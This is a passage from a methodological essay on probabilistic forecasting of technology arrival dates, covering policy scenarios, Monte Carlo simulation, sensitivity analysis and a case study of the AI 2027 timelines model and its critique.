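Suppose the forecaster publishes the averaged median of 5.0 years, which alarms lawmakers who had assumed they had decades. If their reaction raises the chance of restriction from 25% to 60%, with the extra weight taken from current policy, the median moves to 8.8 years. The published forecast was correct only until lawmakers reacted to it. The forecaster could try to publish weights that already allow for the reaction, but would then need to know how strongly lawmakers respond to forecasts, which is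 harder to estimate than the original weights.

How much this matters depends on the audience. An investment fund's private forecast is unlikely to change any law, but a forecast that a government commissions to decide on the law almost certainly will.

Separate forecasts mostly avoid the problem. The range of 8.0 to 12.5 years under restriction stays the same whether or not the forecast helps bring the restriction about. But governments are more likely to restrict a technology when it is advancing quickly, so learning that a restriction has passed is evidence of a fast trend. If the median of g in those cases were 1.1 instead of 1, the median arrival under restriction would be 9.1 years instead of 10. The forecaster should therefore say whether the interval describes what would happen if a government imposed the law regardless of the trend, or what to expect on learning that it had done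 so. The first is the relevant one for choosing a policy.

### How climate modellers divided the work

Van Vuuren and colleagues kept the IPCC's storylines, which are narratives of how the world develops, and assigned probabilities to the inputs within each storyline but not to the storylines themselves. They reasoned that economic growth, for instance, is hard to assign a probability on its own because it depends on whether globalisation continues, but that its plausible range is narrower and easier to judge within a storyline of rapid globalisation. Their Monte Carlo runs of an energy model without climate policy gave cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century. Both the storylines and the sampled inputs contributed to that range.

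An MIT team applied the same division to policy. Morris, Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Representing Socio-Economic Uncertainty in Human System Models*, drew up more than 150 probability distributions for inputs such as population, productivity and the cost of new energy technologies. They gave no distribution to government intervention, although they called it an important source of uncertainty. Instead, they ran a separate set of 400 simulations for each of four levels of intervention:

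| Level of intervention | Median warming by 2091–2100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing measures | 3.5°C | 0.45°C |
| Countries also keep their national pledges | 3.1°C | 0.39°C |
| Emissions limit for staying below 2°C | 1.9°C | 0.23°C |
| Emissions limit for staying below 1.5°C | 1.5°C | 0.18°C |

The researchers chose the limits to produce the last two medians, so those medians are not findings about what policy will achieve. An average would still have hidden a large difference. The medians for existing measures and for the 2°C limit are 1.6°C apart, more than three times the largest standard deviation, so pooling those two sets would leave a gap like the one in the running example.

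Morris and colleagues also used the same 400 samples of the other inputs at every level of intervention, which is worth copying. If the program in the running example uses the same draws of g for current policy and for restriction, and subtracts one arrival time from the other in each run, the delay due to restriction has a median of 5 years and a 90% range of 4.0 to 6.25 years. With separate draws for each policy, the range would widen to 2.6 to 7.7 years, only because some runs would compare a fast trend under one policy with a slow trend under the other.

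Other climate researchers kept estimating weights because some analyses need them. Risk analysis, for example, has to combine the damage in each scenario with its probability. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* addresses this need by comparing the emissions in the standard scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four economic and energy models. It concludes that SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, is unlikely for the second half of the century. These likelihoods are relative, and they depend on what the four models assume about future policy.

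Lempert and colleagues describe a third use of Monte Carlo runs, which needs no agreed weights. The analyst starts with a plan, sorts the runs into those where it works and those where it fails, and looks for what the failures have in common. Suppose an agency is considering a retraining programme that takes seven years and has to finish before the technology arrives. The programme succeeds in 99.6% of the runs under restriction and in fewer than 1% of the others, so its chance of success is about the same as the probability of restriction. If it is worth the money only when the chance of success is at least 40%, the agency only has to decide whether restriction is at least about 40% likely. Officials who disagree over whether the right weight is 10% or 25% can still agree to drop the programme.

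### What AI forecasters have chosen

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, decided to make all its future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", for example without government intervention to slow AI down. It considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. The group had not previously made clear whether its dates for AI milestones allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite.

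The earlier ambiguity affects comparisons of the group's old forecasts. If one forecaster allows for regulation and another doesn't, their medians can differ by years even if they agree completely about the technology.

The new condition removes that confusion but has two drawbacks. It excludes every slowdown, so a reader who takes the dates as plain predictions will tend to expect AI too early. It's also hard to check, because people may disagree about whether ordinary planning rules count as a slowdown, and if a government delays data centres for a year, the condition has failed and nobody can score the forecast. "Current policy continues" would be easier to verify. However, the group has added a part to its model that simulates the training of the leading AI system, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, and can therefore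 also forecast under a named policy.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) differs in treating what British officials can't control as uncertain, but not their own policy choices. It describes five futures, from one in which AI progress slows to one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of them includes any policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. Other governments' behaviour does vary. How far nations cooperate on AI is one of the six uncertainties behind the scenarios, and in one of the futures international standards keep most systems secure.

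The report also excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope, and a reader could not easily add them. Weights that add up to 100% make sense only if exactly one scenario can come true, but these scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future may contain elements of several or move from one to another.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a workshop that put probabilities on policy action. FLI, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The organisers wanted to find out which policies would most reduce the risk from AI. About 20 experts and experienced forecasters started from four scenarios for 2030, identified the developments that would lead to each, and then answered forecasting questions about possible US government policies and coordination between leading labs. They also estimated some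 effects of policy. Their median probability that more than ten organisations would be at the frontier of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily shift them. One of the workshop's stories illustrates why forecasters should assign weights to classes of policy. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, an Interpol task force uncovers the campaign, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning the largest training runs. No one could give that chain of events a useful probability, but the participants could reasonably have estimated the chance of some kind of pause.

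In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of forecast from the same economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. They asked for an all-things-considered forecast of the US economy, a forecast under each of three scenarios for AI progress, and the probability of each scenario. The scenarios describe AI capabilities rather than government policy, and the researchers asked separately about the effects of six policies. But the design would work just as well for policy scenarios.

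The economists gave fairly similar overall forecasts, but they were much less certain about what would happen if AI progress was rapid. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. The overall forecasts alone would not have shown this. A panel on technology timelines could use the same questions to find out whether its members disagree about the chance of a restriction or about how much a restriction would slow the technology.

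### Matching the forecast to the user

A legislator deciding whether to pass a restriction needs a separate interval for each policy. An average that gives restriction a weight of 25% treats the legislator's own decision as a chance event and combines the outcomes the legislator is trying to compare. The UK scenarios and forecasts under a named policy suit this kind of user.

A pension fund or a power company can't choose the law, but it has to decide this year how much to invest. Separate intervals for each policy leave out how likely each policy is, which it needs to know. An averaged forecast suits it better, provided the forecaster publishes the weights. The AI Futures Project's condition is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a technical obstacle will persist, because it excludes politics from the forecast.

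One simulation can serve all of these users if the program records which scenario each run belongs to. Anyone who rejects the published weights can then multiply the chance of arrival under each scenario by their own weight and add the results. With 10% on acceleration, 50% on current policy and 40% on restriction, the chance of arrival within seven years is 60% instead of 75%. This works for probabilities and average arrival times, but not for medians or the ends of intervals. With the original weights, for example, averaging the three medians gives 6 years, while the median of the pooled runs is 5.0. A user who wants a new median or interval therefore has to pool the runs again using the new weights.

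## Running the simulation and finding which input sets the width

The program is short once every input has a distribution. In this version for the running example, r is the correlation between the logarithms of g and m, and c is the chance that the technology never arrives. Both have been zero so far.

```
fix the random seed
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw z1 and z2 from the standard bell curve
    g = exp(0.136 × z1)
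    m = 0.8 × exp(0.286 × (r × z1 + √(1 − r²) × z2))
    draw u between 0 and 1
    if u < c:   T = infinity
    otherwise:  T = 5 / (g × m)
    save g, m and T
sort the values of T
print the 500th, 5,000th and 9,500th, and the share that are infinite
```

Fixing the seed makes the computer produce the same random numbers on every run, so other people can reproduce the result. Saving g and m alongside T lets you check later which of them affects the width of the forecast more.

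Printing the 5th and 95th percentiles of every input before the first full run can reveal mistakes in the distributions. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, simulated the cost of electricity from future fusion plants. For one plant type, their table gives fixed operating costs a lognormal distribution with a σ of 4.833. That implies a 90% range from about 6 cents to more than $500,000 per kilowatt, while the values they collected run from $126 to $265. The number 4.833 is the natural logarithm of the lowest collected value, so somebody probably put it in the wrong place. The average electricity cost they report for these plants is far too low for the program to have sampled from that distribution without limits, which suggests that the mistake is only in the table.

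### How many runs

Any finite number of runs gives a slightly wrong answer. For a percentile, the typical size of the error is

√(p × (1 − p) / N) / f

where p is the percentile as a fraction, N is the number of runs, and f is the share of runs arriving per year around that date. At the upper end of the example's interval, p is 0.95 and f is about 0.031. With 10,000 runs the error is 0.0022 / 0.031 = 0.07 years, or 26 days. At the median it's about nine days.

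A forecaster who doesn't know f can use the sorted list of simulated dates instead. With 95% confidence, the exact upper end lies between the 9,457th and 9,543rd dates. This is a confidence interval in the strict sense because the program can repeat the sampling, but it covers only the error from random sampling.

A million runs would cut the sampling error to 0.007 years but improve nothing else. If the forecaster had put the ends of m's range a factor of 1.7 from the median instead of 1.6, the forecast's upper end would have moved from 10.5 to 11.1 years, a shift eight times the sampling error at 10,000 runs. Few experts could defend choosing one of those factors over the other.

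More runs help when few dates fall near the percentile. In the three-policy forecast with a 5% weight on restriction, the upper end lies in the gap between the two groups of dates, so 10,000 runs still leave an error of about 0.4 years.

The number of runs also matters when each one is slow. Müller, Schöb and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems*, ran a model of the German and British power systems 10,000 times per country, with each run taking 10 to 25 minutes. To make this feasible, they simplified the model, for example by replacing the 8,760 hours of a year with 300 representative time steps. Earlier studies of this kind often used fewer than 500 runs. In the running example, 500 runs would leave an error of 0.3 years at the upper end.

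### Inputs that move together

When the program draws inputs independently, their errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecast has three policy multipliers, for export controls, licensing and electricity supply, each with a log standard deviation of 0.2. If they are independent, their variances add up to 0.12, and the 90% range of their product extends a factor of 1.77 either side of the median. If they always move together, their standard deviations add up to 0.6, and the factor is 2.68. With a median arrival time of 5 years, the range is 2.8 to 8.8 years if the multipliers are independent and 1.9 to 13.4 years if they move together.

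A government that distrusts a technology may well tighten all three policies at once, so independence probably makes the forecast too narrow. To get a correlation between 0 and 1, the program can draw one shared number per run and one separate number for each multiplier, all from the standard bell curve, and combine them:

z = √r × shared + √(1 − r) × own

With r at 0.5, the factor is 2.24.

Correlation can also narrow the interval. If fast progress makes a restriction more likely, a high g tends to come with a low m, and the two partly offset each other. Setting r to −0.5 in the pseudocode gives a range of 4.2 to 9.4 years instead of 3.7 to 10.5.

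Unrelated data sources can measure related things, so having separate sources is a poor reason to assume that inputs are independent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws its six inputs independently for this reason. Yet two of them are the growth of research staff and the growth of AI efficiency, and hiring researchers is one way to improve efficiency.

Values can also be linked from year to year. If the program redrew m every year, good and bad years would average out. With the trend fixed at one doubling a year, the arrival range would shrink to about 4.9 to 7.2 years, compared with 3.9 to 10 when m keeps the same value throughout a run. A law usually stays in force for years, so the narrower range would make the forecast look far too certain.

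Müller and colleagues had to deal with this for technologies that improve over decades. If a run gives a device for making hydrogen an efficiency of 65% in 2030, it shouldn't give a lower figure in 2035. The obvious fix is to redraw the 2035 value until it passes, but they rejected this because it can be slow and it distorts the distributions of later years. They used a Gaussian copula instead, which works in three steps:

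1. Draw one number per model year from the standard bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9 between the years.
2. Convert each number to a percentile.
3. Look up that percentile in the year's own distribution.

With these steps, a path that starts at the 80th percentile tends to stay near it, while each year keeps the distribution the modeller gave it. The same steps work for any set of correlated inputs, whatever the shapes of their distributions.

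They also sort the percentiles and say that this preserves the distributions. If they sort within each path, the distributions are preserved exactly only when the correlation is 1. With five model years and a correlation of 0.9, the highest draw averages nearly 0.4 standard deviations above the median, so sorting shifts the draws for the first and last years by about that much.

They chose 0.9, an unvalidated input, as a compromise between consistent paths and numerical stability. They drew fuel prices independently for each model year and left correlations between the costs of different technologies for future research. Their runs therefore contain too few cases in which several technologies fall short of expectations together.

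### Runs that never arrive

Runs in which the technology never arrives belong at the late end of the sorted list, so a 90% range has no upper date once c exceeds 5%. In the example, c is 8%, so the 95th percentile is "never". The 5th percentile is 3.8 years and the median is 6.5 years. The forecaster can still report that the technology arrives within 11.8 years in 90% of runs.

Deleting the 8% of runs with no arrival would bring back the range of 3.7 to 10.5 years, but that range would describe only the runs in which the technology arrives. Entering the last simulated year as the arrival date for the 8% is no better, because the average would then depend on when the simulation stops.

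In some runs, the forecast event has not happened by the time the simulation ends. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, label such cases "no crossover by 2100", since the simulation can support no stronger claim. Their baseline has about 4 billion humanoid robots and 10.2 billion people in 2100, so it gives no crossover date.

They then worked backwards to calculate how fast robots would have to build more robots for the two populations to be equal by 2100. Across 4,096 combinations of inputs, the median was 0.178 new robots a year for each existing one, with 95% of results between 0.095 and 0.340. A required value like this can be calculated even when there is no arrival date. In the running example, arrival within 7 years requires g × m to be at least 0.71, and a reader who doubts the forecaster's multiplier can judge directly whether 0.71 is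 plausible.

### Which input sets the width

In the running example, ln m has a variance of 0.082 and ln T has a variance of 0.100, so the multiplier accounts for 82% of the variance of the log arrival time. The table shows the effect of changing one spread at a time.

| Change | Middle 90% of arrivals |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 to 10.5 years |
| Halve the spread of m | 4.5 to 8.6 years |
| Double the spread of m | 2.4 to 16.4 years |
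| Halve the spread of g | 3.9 to 10.1 years |
| Double the spread of g | 3.3 to 11.9 years |

Even perfect knowledge of the trend would narrow the interval only from 6.8 years to 6.1. Learning that m was exactly 0.8 would narrow it to 2.8 years. That 59% cut is smaller than m's 82% share of the variance because the interval's width depends on the standard deviation.

The multiplier's 82% share also depends on the spreads the forecaster chose. It falls to about 70% with the wider trend error from Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, and rises to 96% if the experts who estimated m were as overconfident as people usually are.

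When a model is too complicated for algebra, forecasters can estimate such shares with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value:

S = 1 − (average variance of the output once the input is known) / (total variance of the output)

The program estimates the index by making pairs of runs that share the value of one input but have fresh draws of all the others. The index is the correlation between the two outputs across all pairs. If the two arrival dates in each pair are similar when the runs share m, then m accounts for much of the forecast's width. The method needs an extra batch of runs for each input.

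*Efficiency vs Capability* uses these indices to find which inputs drive its result. The paper asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and human staff were held fixed, so its result is a yes or no rather than a date. Growth rates in the table are in log points a year, so 0.69 means one doubling a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
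| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| How quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| How easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

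The shares add up to 61%, and the other 39% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance, so efficiency growth is involved in the remaining 76%, alone or in combination with other inputs.

Varying one input at a time misses such combinations. In this model the acceleration requires two ratios to exceed 1, and at the central values they are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Lowering either the third input in the table to 0.52 or the fourth to 0 alone cuts the capability ratio to about 1.4, so someone testing one input at a time would conclude that neither can change the answer. But lowering both cuts the ratio to 0.54, so the acceleration never happens.

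When causes interact, the share of an effect credited to each also depends on the order in which an analyst removes them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three AI labs racing one another with the same labs under a common rule that slows them all. The labs race because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap.

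A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that vary, and only over the ranges the modeller gave them. Böhnlein and colleagues held the discount rate at 7% in their main simulation, so its share of the variance was zero. Lowering it to 3% or 5% left the spread almost unchanged but cut the mean and median costs by 19% to 38%.

Müller and colleagues deliberately gave wider ranges to the inputs that interested them most. This is reasonable if the aim is to explore possible futures, but part of those inputs' influence then comes from the decision to widen them.

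Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the modeller set up the runs. Zaccone and colleagues found that when robots start building robots later, they can reproduce at a lower rate and still reach parity by 2100. In their runs, a later start also means a larger initial stock of factory-made robots, which more than makes up for the lost years.

Inputs set by judgement are often the influential ones in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues say that uncertain assumptions about automation "dominate the output" of Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might advance once it helps with research.

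### Separating noise from ignorance

The simulation so far mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Progress varies from year to year, and would even if the forecaster knew every input exactly. The multiplier for a particular law is a single number that the forecaster doesn't know. Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg argued in *Different Methods Are Needed to Propagate Ignorance and Variability* (1996) that analysts should keep the two separate and shouldn't represent ignorance with an ordinary probability distribution.

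A two-loop simulation keeps them apart:

1. The outer loop draws one value for each thing the forecaster doesn't know, here the long-run speed of the trend and the multiplier.
2. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates, say, 1,000 futures with different yearly shocks.
3. The program saves the inner loop's range and probabilities, returns to step 1, and does this perhaps 200 times.

In the running example, about two-thirds of the variance of ln g represents future shocks, which belong in the inner loop. The rest is error in the estimated speed and belongs in the outer loop. The table shows the inner loop's results for three values of m, with the speed set at one doubling a year.

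| Multiplier | Middle 90% from yearly shocks | Chance of arrival within 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 to 12.0 years | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5.2 to 7.5 years | 85% |
| 1.28 | 3.3 to 4.7 years | over 99.9% |

The single-loop program gives a 64% chance of arrival within 7 years. But only about 23% of outer draws give a chance between 20% and 80%. In the rest, the multiplier and the speed largely determine whether the technology arrives by then, before any shock occurs.

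Someone who has to act today and accepts the distribution for m can still use the 64%. The second loop is more useful for deciding whether to find out more before acting. Research on the policy could shrink the differences between the rows, but it would not narrow the ranges within each row.

The outer loop still needs a distribution for m, but sometimes a forecaster can defend only limits. Filling in a distribution between them assumes information that nobody has. Suppose a forecaster knows only that each of three multipliers lies between 0.7 and 1.43. With a trend of one doubling a year, arrival could then take anywhere from 1.7 to 14.6 years. If the program draws each multiplier independently and evenly on a log scale, the 90% range is 2.8 to 9.0 years. The range narrows only because the program assumes even spacing and independence, and the forecaster has no evidence for either.

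The alternative is to calculate bounds. If m could be anything from 0.5 to 1.28, the forecaster runs the simulation once at each limit and keeps the usual distribution for g. The two curves enclose every forecast consistent with the limits, and risk analysts call the area between them a probability box. The chance of arrival within 3 years is at most 3%, and the chance within 12 years is at least 91%. For 7 years, the bounds are 0.4% and almost 100%, which are too far apart to be useful.

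The limits are judgements too. If m could be as low as 0.25, the chance of arrival within 12 years could be almost zero. But a reader can see and dispute the assumptions behind the bounds, which is harder with a smooth curve.

### Where each number came from

A source table lists every input and marks it as measured, derived from other inputs, elicited from experts or assumed by the modeller. The table below is for the running example, supposing a panel supplied the multiplier. The last two columns show how the upper end of the 90% range, originally 10.5 years, moves when one entry is changed at a time.

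| Input | Value | Origin | Changed to | New upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed of the trend | 1 doubling a year | Measured | 0.9 | 11.7 years |
| Range of the speed | factor of 1.25 either way | Derived | 1.38 | 11.0 years |
| Threshold | 5 doublings | Assumed | 6 | 12.6 years |
| Median multiplier | 0.8 | Elicited | 0.7 | 12.0 years |
| Range of the multiplier | factor of 1.6 either way | Elicited | 2 | 12.9 years |
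| Correlation of g and m | 0 | Assumed | −0.5 | 9.4 years |
| Start of the policy | today | Assumed | year 2 | about 8.8 years |
| Chance of no arrival | 0 | Assumed | 8% | never |

Only one of the eight entries is a direct measurement. The threshold, the correlation, the start date and the chance of no arrival are the same in every run, so a variance-based analysis would not capture their effect. Changing any one of them can still move the upper end of the forecast by a year or more.

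Gan includes a table of this kind in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a column for whether each number is a target taken from another source, an assumption, a fitted value or something the model implies. A value can be fitted to judgements as well as to data, and it is only as well supported as the weakest number used to derive it. In Gan's model, safety research reduces later danger at a rate of 0.086116 a month. This rate comes from an equation based on two judgements, that the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% under strict regulation, so its five significant figures don't reflect a precise measurement. If the second judgement were 50%, the fitted rate would fall by about 30%, to 0.060.

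Source tables also show where a modeller has added probabilities that the original source didn't give. For electricity demand, Müller and colleagues took four scenarios from Britain's energy system operator and treated the range they cover as the 5th to 95th percentile. The scenarios may be well researched, but the 90% probability that demand falls within their range is the modellers' own assumption.

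### When papers share a judgement

Several 2026 papers calibrate their models to the same judgements from the AI Futures Project, and each reuse can make those judgements seem better supported. The group's worked example of how governments might slow AI down supplies the 18 months that Gan's models allow, at full speed, between AI that automates its own engineering and AI that surpasses human experts. It also supplies the 75% and 40% chances of catastrophe and the one year that a rival would need to catch up with a halted leader. The 40% applies to a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

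Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as the starting point for four papers, and got a different kind of result from each:

- *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that a common rule would stretch the 18 months to 69.
- Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the risk from 75% to 51%.
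- *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that two countries could sustain a pause for about 19 months.
- *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that regulators can't promise both a particular cap on risk and a one-year limit on delay if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value.

Gan says that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. But a later forecaster looking for evidence on how long this period will last could find four papers that use 18 months and mistake them for independent estimates. If the forecaster gave each figure a 90% range of 9 to 36 months, averaging four independent estimates would narrow the range to between 13 and 25 months. Because there is only one estimate here, the range should stay at 9 to 36 months.

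Changing the shared judgements can also change the conclusions. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the share of the gap that Gan attributes to the contest between labs falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over both orders. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make the labs race as fast as the model requires. *Risk Ceilings* cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%. The surveys did not ask about this exact scenario, but the model of racing labs would have no solution with figures that low.

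All four papers have the same author, but modellers also reuse one another's values. *Efficiency vs Capability* requires a value for how easily one AI research task can substitute for another, and states that "no estimate" of it exists. Its central value of 0.61 comes from an earlier model of AI automation, and two other models used 0.67 and 0.5. These models drew on studies of how capital substitutes for labour in the whole economy. None of the three figures comes from measuring AI research, so their similarity doesn't show agreement about it.

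Borrowed ranges can also cause problems. For efficiency growth, the input with the largest influence, the same paper combines four published rates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The lowest had no published range, so the paper borrowed the range of another estimate. It then averaged the four rates and, separately, their spreads. The rate of 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below the median of the resulting distribution, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low, even though one of the four sources supports it. By a rough calculation, drawing from one source at a time would hardly change the share of runs in which efficiency grows fast enough, because averaging in the low rate already lowers the median. But in about one run in six, efficiency would then have almost no chance of growing fast enough.

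To avoid counting a judgement twice, a forecaster can trace each number to the person or dataset that first produced it, and count those origins instead of the papers. Even a large literature may contain no measurements. Böhnlein and colleagues assembled 590 entries from 56 studies of fusion costs, although nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. The spread among those studies shows how much the researchers disagreed. If most of them were too optimistic, as Böhnlein and colleagues suspect, the true cost could lie well outside the simulated range.

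## A documented dispute: the AI 2027 forecast and its successors

The AI Futures Project, whose judgements Gan's papers reuse, has made its own timeline forecasts unusually open to checking. It published the code for its first model, and a critic examined the code in detail and found faults. The forecasters replied, rebuilt the model and graded some of their predictions. Their multipliers represent how much AI helps with AI research, not the effects of policy, and their forecasts now exclude policy slowdowns. But the multipliers work like m in the running example, because they change the speed of a measured trend and their size is a matter of judgement.

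### The April 2025 model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely value and the median can differ a lot when a distribution is lopsided. In the running example, the most likely arrival time is 5.7 years and the median is 6.25 years. Widening the spread to correct for overconfident experts leaves the median at 6.25 years but lowers the most likely time to 3.8 years.

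The dates came from a simulation whose main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does AI researchers' coding much faster and more cheaply than they can. The simpler of its two methods had five steps:

1. Start from METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes.
2. Draw a doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9.
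3. Draw the shape of growth. Exponential growth got a probability of roughly 40%, and so did "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Calculate when the horizon reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median for this was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years. Then add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI's help with research. A multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 and climbs to a judged value at arrival. The program averages it with 1, because computing power gets no such help.

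The forecasters preferred a second method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning engineering tasks. It then ran the time-horizon calculation to a lower threshold and added judgment-based estimates of how long the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases, would take to close. At the central values, the time-horizon stage took about 18 months and the gaps took 24.5, so direct guesses about a future technology accounted for more than half of the combined time.

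### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This can never exceed 10 × d, however large n is. With d at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table applies the formula to the model's central values, before any help from AI research.

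| From | To | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder just 15 months later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The starting value hardly affected the superexponential runs, but someone who checked only the median would have missed this problem because the starting value still affected the other runs.

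titotal also showed that the data could not identify the right curve. Two curves with three fitted parameters each matched the 11 measured AI models about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of a few months. Other curves with a plausible story behind them put the superhuman coder less than a year away, ten years away, or never.

Another test applied the research multiplier formula to past years. The formula implied that AI progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times its normal speed, although AI tools could hardly have been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. To get a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the formula would need a value of only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives, which is almost no acceleration. The multiplier mattered to the result because removing it moved Lifland's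 median four years later. Any forecaster whose multiplier changes over time can run the same test without new data.

The write-up described fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best human. The code instead used ranges based on each forecaster's judgement: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. The forecasters had also guessed the curve's ceiling, setting it at a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached.

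### Errors and disagreements

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The table separates objections about mistakes from objections about whether to model something without data.

| Objection | What kind of objection it is | What the forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| A widely shared graph did not show a typical run of the model | Error | Agreed, and promised to fix it |
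| Companies now release models sooner after training, which makes recent progress look faster than it was; the write-up had counted this as evidence of acceleration | Error in reasoning | Dropped the argument |
| The 10% shortening never varied between runs | Missing uncertainty | Varied it in the next version |
| The RE-Bench dates came from judgement | Unclear description, plus a dispute about method | Promised a clearer description, defended the judgement |
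| The research multiplier implied slow progress in 2022 | Inconsistent inputs | Had not studied the point closely; later rebuilt this part |
| No data supported superexponential growth | Whether to model without data | Kept it |
| The model had too many inputs for so few data points | Whether to model without data | Kept them |

The graph error had a lasting effect on how people judged the forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by early 2026 METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model at AI 2027's speed, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph. Anyone relying on that graph would have concluded that AI progress was well behind the forecast.

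On the last two rows, the forecasters replied that they would like more validation but couldn't get it while including every highly relevant factor. This is a reasonable defense of including AI's help to research, since leaving it out means assuming that this help is zero, which no data support either. But it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2% or 20%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

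They also called the model the "least bad" one available, and titotal declined to offer an alternative. Someone who has to decide now may reasonably use the least bad model, but that ranking doesn't show how often the model's 80% ranges would contain the truth. The longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the admitted mistakes made the model "bad".

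The most useful way to answer such a dispute is to publish the result with and without the contested input. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for one input. They report that for a reader who is very confident that growth has no built-in superexponential tendency, but who accepts their other choices, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls significantly but stays above 10%. Open code lets readers make such comparisons themselves. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, mentions that its author had already tried the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero.

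### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group released a rebuilt simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, and new data mattered less. The old model's estimate of this speedup had failed titotal's backward test.

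The medians then moved earlier again. The table shows when two of the authors expected the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

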